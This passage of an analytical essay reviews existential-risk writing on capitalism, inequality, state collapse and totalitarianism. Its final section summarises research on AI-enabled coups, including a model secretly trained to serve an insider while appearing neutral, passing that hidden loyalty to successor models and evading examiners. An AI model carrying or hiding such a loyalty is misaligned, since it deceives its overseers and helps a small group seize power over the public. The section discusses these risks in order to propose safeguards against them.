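The first claim goes beyond Venkatesh's definition, which covers who makes decisions about production but not who controls the government. He concedes that the philosopher John Rawls's "property-owning democracy", in which most people would own some capital, might avoid class rule, but says every capitalist society so far has had a ruling class of this kind. He also accepts that politicians have interests of their own, and quotes the Marxist Karl Kautsky's remark that "the capitalist class rules but does not govern". This is the beginning of a theory of the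 state that explains why governments sometimes defy business and why they usually stop short of seriously threatening it.

As evidence, he cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy matches the wishes of the rich and of business groups much better than those of average citizens. Critics point out that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most of the issues the study covered. Ordinary voters can also block long-term policies. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests, many of them by people who drove long distances to modestly paid jobs.

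Venkatesh's best reason to expect more from democracy is that altruism is easier for voters than for companies. A voter who supports a costly safety law loses very little by it, while a company that adopts the same standard alone may go bankrupt. For example, Chuck Prince, who ran Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis, had doubts about mortgage investments but expanded into them as rivals pulled ahead.

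The strong argument has a tension, though, because owners powerful enough to prevent a carbon tax are also powerful enough to prevent their own replacement. Venkatesh admits that replacing capitalism may be so difficult that longtermists should work on moderate reforms.

### What planned economies did

The Soviet Union nationalized industry, yet by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than the United States ever had. To irrigate cotton, its planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, and most of the sea dried up. The army tested biological weapons on an island in that sea.

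The Soviet Union built a large biological weapons programme without any shareholders profiting from it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to the American House of Representatives, reports that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and at least seven or eight plants stood ready to make thousands of tons of disease agents within a year if war with America seemed likely.

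Rivalry between states explains much of the Soviet germ-warfare programme, but not all of it. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it. American agents had encouraged this belief with false stories. But the programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and Leitenberg doubts that the American deception influenced the decision to break the treaty. He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, generals and arms officials. Military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the rest of the Politburo, and those who had run the programme kept their posts even after Boris Yeltsin promised to dismiss them.

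The American arsenal is also poor evidence against capitalism, because the government decides whether to buy warheads, and Venkatesh's own definition does not count government decisions as capitalist. He suggests nationalising industries that drive catastrophic risk, including arms and AI, but the nuclear record shows that public control does not necessarily remove the danger.

Venkatesh can fairly answer that he never proposed Soviet planning. He says we should distrust people who claim to act for society, and wants voters to hold them to account. The Soviet record shows that ending private ownership is not enough, but it is weak evidence about a democratic alternative. No large industrial country has combined free elections with a mainly non-capitalist economy for long, so nobody knows how one would handle dangerous technology.

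### Why a larger catastrophe may not stop a race

Competition can produce the same result among companies and among states. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied a race in which the winner takes nearly everything but a disaster would hit everyone. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100, preparing to deploy costs 10, and deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever does it.

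| What happens | My expected result if a catastrophe costs me 1,000 | If it costs me 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| I deploy first | −130 | −330 |
| My rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both players would be better off if nobody deployed. But a player who expects the rival to deploy gains 70 by deploying first, however bad the catastrophe would be, because the loss from the catastrophe is the same in both rows. A country that nationalised its AI companies would still face this incentive in competition with other countries.

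The result depends on each side expecting its rival to deploy. If one side's waiting would persuade the other to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, provided the danger outweighs the advantage of winning.

### Taxes, liability and regulation

Tan proposes two remedies that keep companies privately owned. The first makes only the player who deploys liable for a catastrophe. In his two-player model, the liability has to equal both players' combined losses, or 2,000 in the table's first column. With a 20 per cent chance of having to pay, the payoff from deploying first would be −530, and waiting would be better. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the players split it equally, the payoff is −170 for deploying first and −160 for letting the rival deploy,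 so waiting is again better.

Neither is easy to enforce. After an extinction nobody would be left to sue, and even the richest company could pay for only a fraction of a global disaster. A government would have to demand the money beforehand, and it couldn't make a rival government pay.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say that a tax on AI could discourage harm, compensate the people harmed and pay for inspectors. Tax offices already exist, and the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, so the industry does not always get its way. But catastrophic risk is harder to measure than electricity use, and a tax on electricity would fall equally on a dangerous system and a harmless one that used the same amount of power. Faivre and Cen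 also warn that companies may move their computing abroad or capture the politicians who write the tax.

Regulation has had at least one great success. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, capitalist and communist governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. Few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes, so agreement was much easier than it is on fossil fuels. The case still counts against the claim that governments can't protect future people while capitalism predominates. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues, in more general terms, that the far future calls for adapting existing liberal institutions rather than creating radically new ones.

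### Inequality as a cause of risk

Capitalist countries differ greatly in how equal they are, so inequality may matter whether or not Venkatesh is right. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) examine inequality in income after taxes and benefits within rich countries. They argue that it probably raises existential risk because it helps rich people capture public institutions and weakens the trust that people need to pay for public goods together. It may also increase political polarisation and so the risk of conflict. Recent studies link inequality to higher carbon emissions in rich countries, but to lower ones in poorer countries, because people who escape poverty start to buy cars.

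Schmidt and Juijn call their long-term argument somewhat speculative, and its evidence is indirect. In one study they cite, more equal countries had fewer deaths in natural disasters than unequal countries of similar wealth. Another found a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the American House of Representatives. But any two things that rise together for decades will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

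It also matters which kind of inequality a government reduces. The study of growth that they trust most found that economies grew more slowly when the poorest 40 per cent fell behind, but not when the very rich pulled further ahead. Their worry about captured institutions, however, mainly concerns the very rich. Higher wages for cleaners would address the first problem but would not reduce a billionaire's lobbying budget. Robeyns (2025), in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, therefore wants policymakers to tackle extreme wealth as well as poverty.

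*Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model* (Valade, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2026) simulates how concentrated wealth might block a move away from polluting industries. Each simulated person invests in either a polluting or a clean sector, weighing returns against environmental damage. The richest 0.1 per cent ignore the damage because they feel immune to it, and concern rises steadily from them to the poorest. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. When the coefficient starts at 0.70, the clean sector takes over. At 0.76 this happens in about half the runs, and at 0.85 the economy stays polluting for the full hundred years. Most rich countries fall between about 0.75 and 0.85.

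The result follows largely from the assumption that richer people worry less, so it shows how inequality could block the transition but not that it does. The outcome depended on where the rich put their money, and inequality persisted, and sometimes grew, in runs where the clean sector won. Valade and colleagues conclude that inequality in itself is neither good nor bad for the transition.

Ownership could matter much more if machines replaced most human work. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that the need for workers has so far limited the power of capital, because a hammer is worth little without someone to use it. If AI removed that need, he expects nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or their heirs. He thinks only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich became unprecedentedly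 generous. A tax in one country would encourage owners to move their capital elsewhere, so governments would have to cooperate as closely as they would on disarmament.

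## "Goliath's Curse": a theory of the state drawn from past collapses

Only governments can tax or regulate the owners of capital, and governments ordered the largest arsenals in history. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) tries to explain why states behave as they do. The book is the fullest attempt from within existential-risk studies to supply the theory of the state that the field lacks. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Kemp (2024) had already complained that the field hardly studied states.

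Kemp studies old collapses to find causes that today's dangers share. In 1950 the world had one well-known global risk, nuclear weapons. Governments later scrapped most of their warheads but started new arms races in drones and algorithms. He considers technical remedies, such as controllable AI, useful but short-termist, because they leave the causes of arms races in place.

### What a Goliath is

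Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that imposes rules on the people of a territory and extracts resources from them. His broader term, "Goliath", means a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Rome's Goliath included its government as well as the older power of masters over slaves and of men over women. The name comes from the heavily armed biblical giant whom a shepherd killed with one stone.

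Kemp objects to the common description of Rome as a civilisation, because the word comes from a Latin term for restraint and good conduct, and Rome crucified slaves. The word doesn't suit Cahokia either, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi whose priests had dozens of young women killed for elite funerals. The usual checklists for identifying a civilisation also fail, since the Incas had no writing and hunter-gatherers traded over long distances.

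"Goliath" is just as loaded a word. Kemp also includes extraction in his definition of a state, so the claim that every state extracts is true by definition. Calling Denmark a Goliath doesn't settle whether Danes get more from their taxes than they pay. In a 2026 Peace Magazine article, also titled *Goliath's Curse*, Stephen Riggins complains that Kemp has little to say about the cultural creations that give life meaning.

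### How hierarchies form, grow and weaken

In a long profile of Kemp, Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, sets out the three "Goliath fuels" that allow domination to take hold:

- Lootable resources are easy to see, steal and store. A tax collector can find and measure a grain harvest much more easily than a forager's varied diet.
- Monopolisable weapons are ones that a small group can keep for itself. Anyone can sharpen a wooden spear, but few people could obtain the metals for a bronze sword.
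- Caged land is hard to leave. Egyptian farmers lived beside a river with desert on both sides.

Hunter-gatherers usually mocked or exiled, and sometimes killed, anyone who tried to dominate them. A man with a full granary and a monopoly on swords could reward his followers and punish anyone who mocked him. Other ambitious people then competed with him for status through feasts, monuments and wars, and took more from everyone below them to supply these. Kemp thinks this competition favours callous, vain and manipulative people. The competition also spreads, because a city threatened by an aggressive neighbour often turns to a strongman of its own.

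In Kemp's account, growing inequality eventually makes a Goliath brittle. Ordinary people have less reason to defend it, elites fight one another over the spoils, and rulers put keeping power ahead of dealing with a drought or an invasion. The collapse may be blamed on the drought, though a more equal society might have survived it. Kilian (2025) points out in *The Cost of Greatness* that much of this account comes from Peter Turchin, who attributes collapse to competition within the elite and a widening gap between rich and poor.

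One of Kemp's main examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey. For about 1,000 years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. House sizes then began to diverge, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient doubled in three centuries. A few centuries later the settlement was empty. Cahokia had grown to between 10,000 and 15,000 people by about 1100, but it lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of instability.

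### Whether inequality was the cause

These cases show that inequality came before collapse, which is weaker evidence that it caused collapse than it seems. Kemp writes, in a passage quoted in Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), that rising wealth inequality "may be close to an iron law throughout history". If inequality nearly always rises, it will precede nearly every collapse, but also long periods in which nothing collapses. Kemp needs to show that societies where inequality rose quickly fell sooner than similar ones where it didn't. The two halves of the Roman Empire allow one such comparison, since the west fell in the fifth century and the east lasted another thousand years. If the theory is right, the east should have been more equal, or at least have shared power more widely.

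Kemp's common factors in collapse include overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership as well as inequality, according to *Goliath's Curse*, Ikenberry's (2026) short review in *Foreign Affairs*. But Kemp returns to inequality most, and Riggins thinks he exaggerates its harm. *The People's History of Collapse*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Kemp that inequality drives fragility. A series of case histories cannot show how much each cause contributed when several usually occur together.

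### Do states age?

Kemp also helped conduct a statistical study of how a state's chance of ending changes with its age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) is based on survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study patient deaths. It covers 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and, in a separate analysis, 291 societies from Seshat, a large historical database.

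The 324 states came from Kemp's own list, MOROS, named after the Greek god of doom. He compiled it from surveys of empires, Seshat, an encyclopedia and a register of modern states, and by 2024 it covered more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. To qualify, a state had to be able to impose rules, have authority that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuously control more than one city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed and left out 30 doubtful cases, including the Maya and Minoan Crete.

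For each state, Kemp recorded the start and end dates that historians generally accept, with a low and a high estimate where they disagree. The Byzantine Empire, for example, ended either in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Ottomans captured the city. An "end" can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. The book gives an average lifespan of 326 years for states and 155 for the largest empires. These averages measure how long political arrangements lasted, not how often societies collapsed.

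Scheffer and his co-authors found that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. In BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), the researchers say the pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference. The title of a blog post about Scheffer's study, Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), is misleading, because 200 years is roughly when the risk stops rising, not when a state is due to end.

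Another explanation, from Wand's *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024), is that short-lived states may be missing from the record. Suppose 1,000 states each face a 0.4 per cent risk of ending every year, whatever their age. About 180 end in their first fifty years, and about 150 of the remaining 820 end in the next fifty, so the risk is 18 per cent in both periods. If half of those 180 left too little evidence for historians to count them, the record contains 910 states, of which 90 ended in their first fifty years. The risk then appears to rise with age, from 10 per cent in the first fifty years to 18 per cent in the next.

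Wand's model multiplies two curves. The first, e^(−at), describes how lifespans are distributed if the risk is constant. The second, 1 − e^(−bt), is the chance that a state which lasted *t* years enters the database. The product fits the MOROS data almost as well as the ageing model does, and the Seshat data somewhat less well. Wand did not set out to refute the study, which had acknowledged that poorly documented states might be missing. Lifespans alone can't show which explanation is right. The idea of lost resilience has some support from separate evidence that Neolithic farmers in Europe and Pueblo societies in North America recovered more slowly from droughts shortly before they collapsed.

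Even if states do age, the study does not show why, because it did not measure inequality. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who co-wrote the study, stresses a society's internal dynamics over outside triggers, but environmental damage could weaken a state from within, as inequality could. The levelling-off is also hard to explain on Kemp's theory. If inequality keeps growing, the risk should too, unless the states that survive their first two centuries tend to be those that reformed or were sturdier from the start.

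A computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* produces a similar timescale in a different way. States that formed after an earlier crisis lasted about 200 years, because they started with large populations and soon had more would-be elites than positions for them. Only 30 per cent of the simulated states fell from this internal pressure, while growing neighbours annexed the rest. But all the largest empires fell from within, which is closer to Kemp's account.

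### Protection or extortion

Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a common ruler people live in a state of war, so it is rational for them to obey a sovereign who protects them from one another. Kemp replies that humans managed without rulers for most of their history. Two anthropologists examined nearly 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites older than 10,000 BC and found few signs of violence and none of war. People also traded obsidian over 160 kilometres some 200,000 years ago, which would have been difficult if the groups along the way had been at war.

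The evidence suggests that early humans did not live in a war of all against all, but Kemp overstates how safe they were. He cites an estimate that about 1.3 per cent of Palaeolithic deaths were violent, compared with 0.9 per cent of deaths today from homicide and war. The Palaeolithic share is lower only when he adds suicides to the modern figure. Early humans also had shorter lives. If their life expectancy was about 30 years and ours is about 73, those shares imply roughly 43 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people then and 12 now.

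Hobbes's argument doesn't require people to be vicious. Two peaceful strangers may each strike first because neither can trust the other. Members of a small band can watch one another or walk away, but eight billion people can't. Hobbes compared kings, who had no ruler above them, to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, and the comparison fits nuclear-armed governments well.

Kemp's view is closer to that of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who in the 1980s compared European state-making to organised crime. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. Rulers who wanted to fight wars needed money, so they built tax offices and suppressed rivals at home, which let them fight larger wars. Rome fits the pattern, since the Republic was at war for well over 90 per cent of the time between 410 and 101 BC. But Tilly also described how rulers had to bargain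 with those who supplied money and soldiers, and sometimes conceded rights and parliaments in return, so that a protection racket could become more like Hobbes's protector. Tilly explains better than Kemp why states that fight well survive and spread, while Kemp says more about why powerful states fail from within.

### Who gains when a state falls

Ordinary people should suffer when a state falls if Hobbes is right, but many should be better off if states are mostly rackets. Kemp warns that the surviving accounts come mainly from the elites who lost most. One Egyptian lament about the end of the Old Kingdom mentions war and famine but gives more space to complaints that servants speak freely and the poor own beds. Archaeologists have found that commoners' tombs became richer in the same period.

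Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. Somalia had improved on most measures, even relative to its neighbours, though school enrolment and adult literacy fell. Kemp concludes that Somalia "was better off stateless".

That conclusion is too strong. Comparing the late 1980s with about 2000 leaves out the famine of the early 1990s, which probably killed more than 200,000 people while militias looted food aid. The late 1980s were also the last years of a brutal dictatorship already at war with its own citizens, so the comparison shows that Somalis could do better than under that government, but they might have done better still under a decent one.

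The evidence from skeletons has a similar problem. By the end of the western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and they grew taller after it fell. But when a population shrinks, each survivor has more land, so survivors can be healthier because others have died. The Black Death, which killed up to half of Europe's population, also reduced inequality. Kemp acknowledges that every collapse has winners and losers, but Riggins reports the criticism that Kemp exaggerates both the dark side of governments and the benefits of their fall.

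### Collapse in a connected world with nuclear weapons

Kemp regards today's states and corporations as parts of one "Global Goliath". Its lootable resources are data and fossil fuels, its monopolisable weapons are nuclear warheads and drones, and its cage is made of borders and mass surveillance. This idea underlies his claim that a few powerful institutions produce most catastrophic risk. He does not welcome the next collapse, because people would have less to fall back on. Those who fled an ancient city could return to farming or foraging, but most people now live in cities, and the planet could not feed eight billion hunter-gatherers. He compares modern society to a ladder whose rungs break off as people climb it, so a fall does more damage the higher they get.

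When a nuclear state collapses, it leaves behind warheads rather than the swords that past empires left. This has happened once, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with nuclear weapons in what became four new countries. Three of them gave theirs up within five years. That is encouraging, but the break-up was unusually peaceful and other governments were stable enough to help.

According to Peace Magazine, Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20 to 50 per cent. His database can't supply such a figure, because it records the ends of separate states and contains no global collapse. Reducing inequality within countries also might not stop an arms race between them, since two fairly equal societies could still arm because they feared each other.

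### Predictions about present states

The ageing study is little help in predicting which states will fail next. The United States turned 250 in 2026, which would put it on the level part of the curve, where another century makes no difference to the risk. France could be counted as over a thousand years old, or only as old as its 1958 constitution. Modern states also may not follow the ancient pattern. In *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, the risk of political change in some countries started high, levelled off and then rose, whereas newly established ancient states seemed the safest. But the two studies count different things, because a country can change its political system without ceasing to exist.

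Kemp's theory of inequality is easier to turn into a prediction, namely that unequal countries should cope worse with the same shock. Schmidt and Juijn's evidence that more equal countries lose fewer people in natural disasters fits this. But South Africa has been among the world's most unequal countries for decades without collapsing, while the Soviet Union collapsed with fairly low income inequality. Kemp could correctly answer that power in the Soviet Union was extremely unequal. But if either kind of inequality can explain a collapse, he has to say in advance which one matters and how much of it is dangerous, or almost any collapse will seem to confirm the theory.

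### Who could restrain a Goliath

Reviewers have criticised Kemp's remedies more than his history. He proposes taxing wealth, cancelling debts, breaking up monopolies and setting a global minimum wage, and he told Wismayer that nobody should own more than $10 million. Ted Trainer, writing for Resilience, calls these ideas "stunningly naive" because Kemp doesn't explain how anyone could carry them out in a society that Goliaths control. Trainer also complains that Kemp barely mentions capitalism. The Irish Times reviewer also finds Kemp better at diagnosis than at solutions.

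Trainer rightly objects that elites who control governments can block reform, a problem that also weakens Venkatesh's case for replacing capitalism. Kemp can reply that unions and public health campaigns have won reforms from hostile elites. Trainer's own plan, to build self-sufficient local communities while the present system breaks down, would leave nobody able to dismantle a warhead or stop a company from building a dangerous machine.

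The political theorist David Runciman has argued that individuals can't defeat giant corporations and that only the state, itself a kind of Goliath, is strong enough to restrain them. Most of Kemp's remedies depend on this, since the state would have to enforce a wealth cap and break up monopolies. He therefore objects less to the state's strength than to who controls it. A government able to confiscate every fortune above $10 million would be a formidable Goliath, and Kemp's main safeguard is to give ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, a direct part in its decisions.

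## Permanent totalitarianism and seizures of power in the field's own research

A government able to confiscate every large fortune might also become impossible to remove. Existential-risk researchers have worried about such a government since the field began, which is the best evidence against the charge that they ignore power. But for a long time most of them listed permanent tyranny as a possible disaster without studying how it would come about. Since 2025 some have asked who could seize a state with the help of AI, and why governments serve their citizens at all.

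### Tyranny in the founding paper

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is a sudden extinction. A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents the "posthuman" civilisation he hoped for. A shriek produces only a narrow and mostly undesirable version of it. In a whimper, such a civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

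Political domination appears twice on this list. One of the crunches is a world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that stops technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts. One of the shrieks is a repressive world regime with advanced technology. Bostrom suggested that a small group could create this regime if it controlled the first superintelligent machine and chose its goals. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

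The idea has stayed in the field's basic vocabulary. *Existential risk*, a reference entry for AI safety researchers by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. Independent states are one of the main obstacles to a world dictatorship, so his rule would weaken a protection against one existential risk in order to reduce others. Other researchers have considered similar trade-offs. According to Nathan and Hyams, Bruce Tonn asked how large a risk would have to be to justify ubiquitous controls on society or putting a state on a war footing.

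### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of permanent totalitarianism in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a post on the economics website Econlib (2005), he mentioned that most of the book's other contributors were natural scientists.

Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature as well as stay in power. They have an official ideology and a single party under a leader, and they control the police, the army, the media and the economy. Authoritarian governments ask less of people, and many provide reasonable prosperity, so he expects them to last longer than totalitarian ones.

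Caplan also thinks totalitarianism makes other disasters worse, because people are afraid to report bad news that might sound like dissent. Stalin, for instance, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. But Caplan warns against overstating this, because a government that controls the whole economy can be very good at crash programmes. Stalin built an atomic bomb remarkably quickly.

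The Nazis lost power after less than 13 years, and only through military defeat. Caplan sees no sign that Hitler would otherwise have lost power at home. The Soviet and Chinese regimes lost their totalitarian character when their leaders died and less committed people replaced them. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Three decades later, the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping relaxed the party's control over daily life after Mao died in 1976.

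Caplan thinks the new leaders of these systems lost their conviction largely because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. High officials saw the most of these countries because they were the most likely to travel. Caplan rejects the explanation that the systems changed because they didn't work, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

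A regime could prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas, and it might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. In Caplan's account, totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their successors to freer countries and growing weak.

North Korea has coped with this dilemma better than Caplan's argument suggests. Its rulers have twice handed power from father to son, and the state has lasted 78 years, longer than communist rule lasted in Russia. It is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion dangerous even for the richest neighbour. The case supports his view that totalitarianism can last, but weakens his claim that free countries will eventually overwhelm an isolated dictatorship.

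### How a regime could become permanent

A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind other states. Caplan thinks a world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be almost as stable.

Technology could help such a regime, though not mainly through surveillance. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people fearful by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but it could not identify secret sceptics rising through the party. Caplan worries that brain scans and genetic tests might exclude such people, and that drugs would make citizens docile. He adds that a leader who never aged would not need a successor. If he is right, the world authority in Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance would do more to make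 a tyranny permanent than the cameras it controlled.

Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, through mergers like the one under way in the European Union or through a global environmental agency that slowly acquired more powers. It might become totalitarian later, when no free country remained outside it. Fear of catastrophe could speed up the process, so he warned people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat".

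Bostrom objected in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He also suggested that the first country to master AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before anyone could use it to rearrange world politics. The book's chapter on nanotechnology, by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, ranked war and domination by governments that had the technology as its two greatest dangers. They thought the technology might arrive before 2020, but it did not.

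Caplan also estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
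| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan offers these figures as guesses that make his beliefs easier to criticise. They do not fit perfectly with the rest of his chapter. If the overall probability is 5 per cent, and the probability if the number of countries falls to one is 25 per cent, then the chance of that fall can be at most about 20 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge within a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the overall probability should be above 12.5 per cent. He could reconcile the two by saying that the world government he expects would leave separate countries in place, as the European Union has so far.

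Caplan's figures can still help test the case for world government. Suppose Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe applied to each of the next ten centuries, and a world government would halve it to one in twelve. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years would rise from about 16 to about 42 per cent, a gain of 26 percentage points. On Caplan's figures, merging all countries into one raises the chance of lasting tyranny by about 25 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the gain and the added risk nearly cancel. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, and on these figures anyone who thinks so should reject world government.

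His remedies follow from his distrust of governments. He would let individuals use new technologies freely, scrutinise what governments do with them, and keep many governments competing for people and capital. He says very little about private power, and the scrutiny he recommends would not apply to a company that owned the best genetic tests or the best AI.

### Ord's dystopias and the report on malevolent leaders

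In *The Precipice*, Ord broadened the category from totalitarianism to "unrecoverable dystopia", which he divided according to who wants it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as Orwell's ruling party does. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the result, but people can't coordinate to change it. Competition might push everyone into a way of life they all dislike. In a desired dystopia, people are content with a world that falls far short of what they could have had, perhaps because they never recognise some great injustice.

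The desired kind is the hardest to defend, for the reasons Cremer and Kemp gave. Someone has to decide that a contented population is wrong about its own future. The undesired kind is more useful for political analysis, because it shows that people can lose control without a dictator.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann concentrate on the people who might run an enforced dystopia. They call people "malevolent" who have a strong combination of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others. They argue that several of the worst dictators, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, had these traits, and that someone like them could do permanent harm with advanced AI or control of a world government. They propose research into tests for these traits that are hard to cheat, and political reforms that make it harder for malevolent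 people to rise. They also want AI projects to consider the character of anyone who would control a very powerful system.

Testing would be difficult even if the science were good. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 59 people, about 50 of whom would not be malevolent. A ruler who controlled the test could also use it to disqualify opponents.

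Kemp would add that competition for status and power rewards callous people, so other callous people will replace the ones a test removes. This suggests that limits on an office are more dependable than tests of the people who want it. Character still matters, though, since Caplan's history shows how much changed when Khrushchev replaced Stalin.

These ideas have reached people outside the small group that developed them. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, directs readers to Caplan's chapter and the report by Althaus and Baumann.

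### How a small group could seize a state

A person who wants to overthrow a government has always needed help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to collect taxes, and engineers have to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the troops he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted within three hours to end it.

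In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. (This is not the Davidson who criticised Bostrom and Ord.) They expect AI systems to become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and an AI system will refuse an order only if someone has trained it to.

The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will cooperate. In an invented example, a plot needs 50 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If AI can replace 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five cooperate is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. Adding more machines does not restore the protection, because a thousand copies of the same AI model will probably all make the same choice and so amount to a single check.

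Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which such a plot could develop. In the most overt, a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey the leader personally. A president might automate much of the army, citing speed or a foreign threat, and insist that the systems follow the commander-in-chief. Once the systems could control the country without human help, the president could ignore courts and elections, and no soldier would be able to object.

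In another scenario, an executive or engineer at an AI company trains a model to secretly serve their own interests while appearing to serve everyone. The company uses the model to help build its successors, and the model passes its hidden loyalty on to them. Governments and businesses then give these successors important roles, including military ones. The plotter can wait until enough of them are in place before seizing power.

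The remaining way is through a head start, which requires no hidden loyalty. A few people at the leading AI project might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Caplan dismissed this possibility when Bostrom raised it. He has been right so far, because several companies have stayed close to one another, but nobody knows whether that will continue if AI takes over most of the research.

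Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each route. To counter personal loyalty, they want companies and governments to agree that AI systems will obey the law and refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. In January 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind for its model Claude, covering even requests from Anthropic itself. To counter secret loyalties, Davidson and his co-authors want independent experts to examine how companies train their models. They also call for security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with the models. Finally, they want companies to be open about what their systems can do and to share access to them, so that no small group has exclusive access to the best ones.

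The rule against helping with coups is easy to adopt, but the company that writes it also trains the model and could secretly train it differently. The independent examinations therefore matter more. They will be hard, because an examiner has to find a loyalty that someone has hidden and that may appear only in circumstances the examiner never tries.

Giving more people access to the most capable systems makes a coup harder but increases the chance that a terrorist will obtain such a system. Restricting access to a few trusted people does the reverse. Davidson and his co-authors recommend a middle course in which several institutions have access and none has it alone, just as two officers must turn their keys before a missile can launch.

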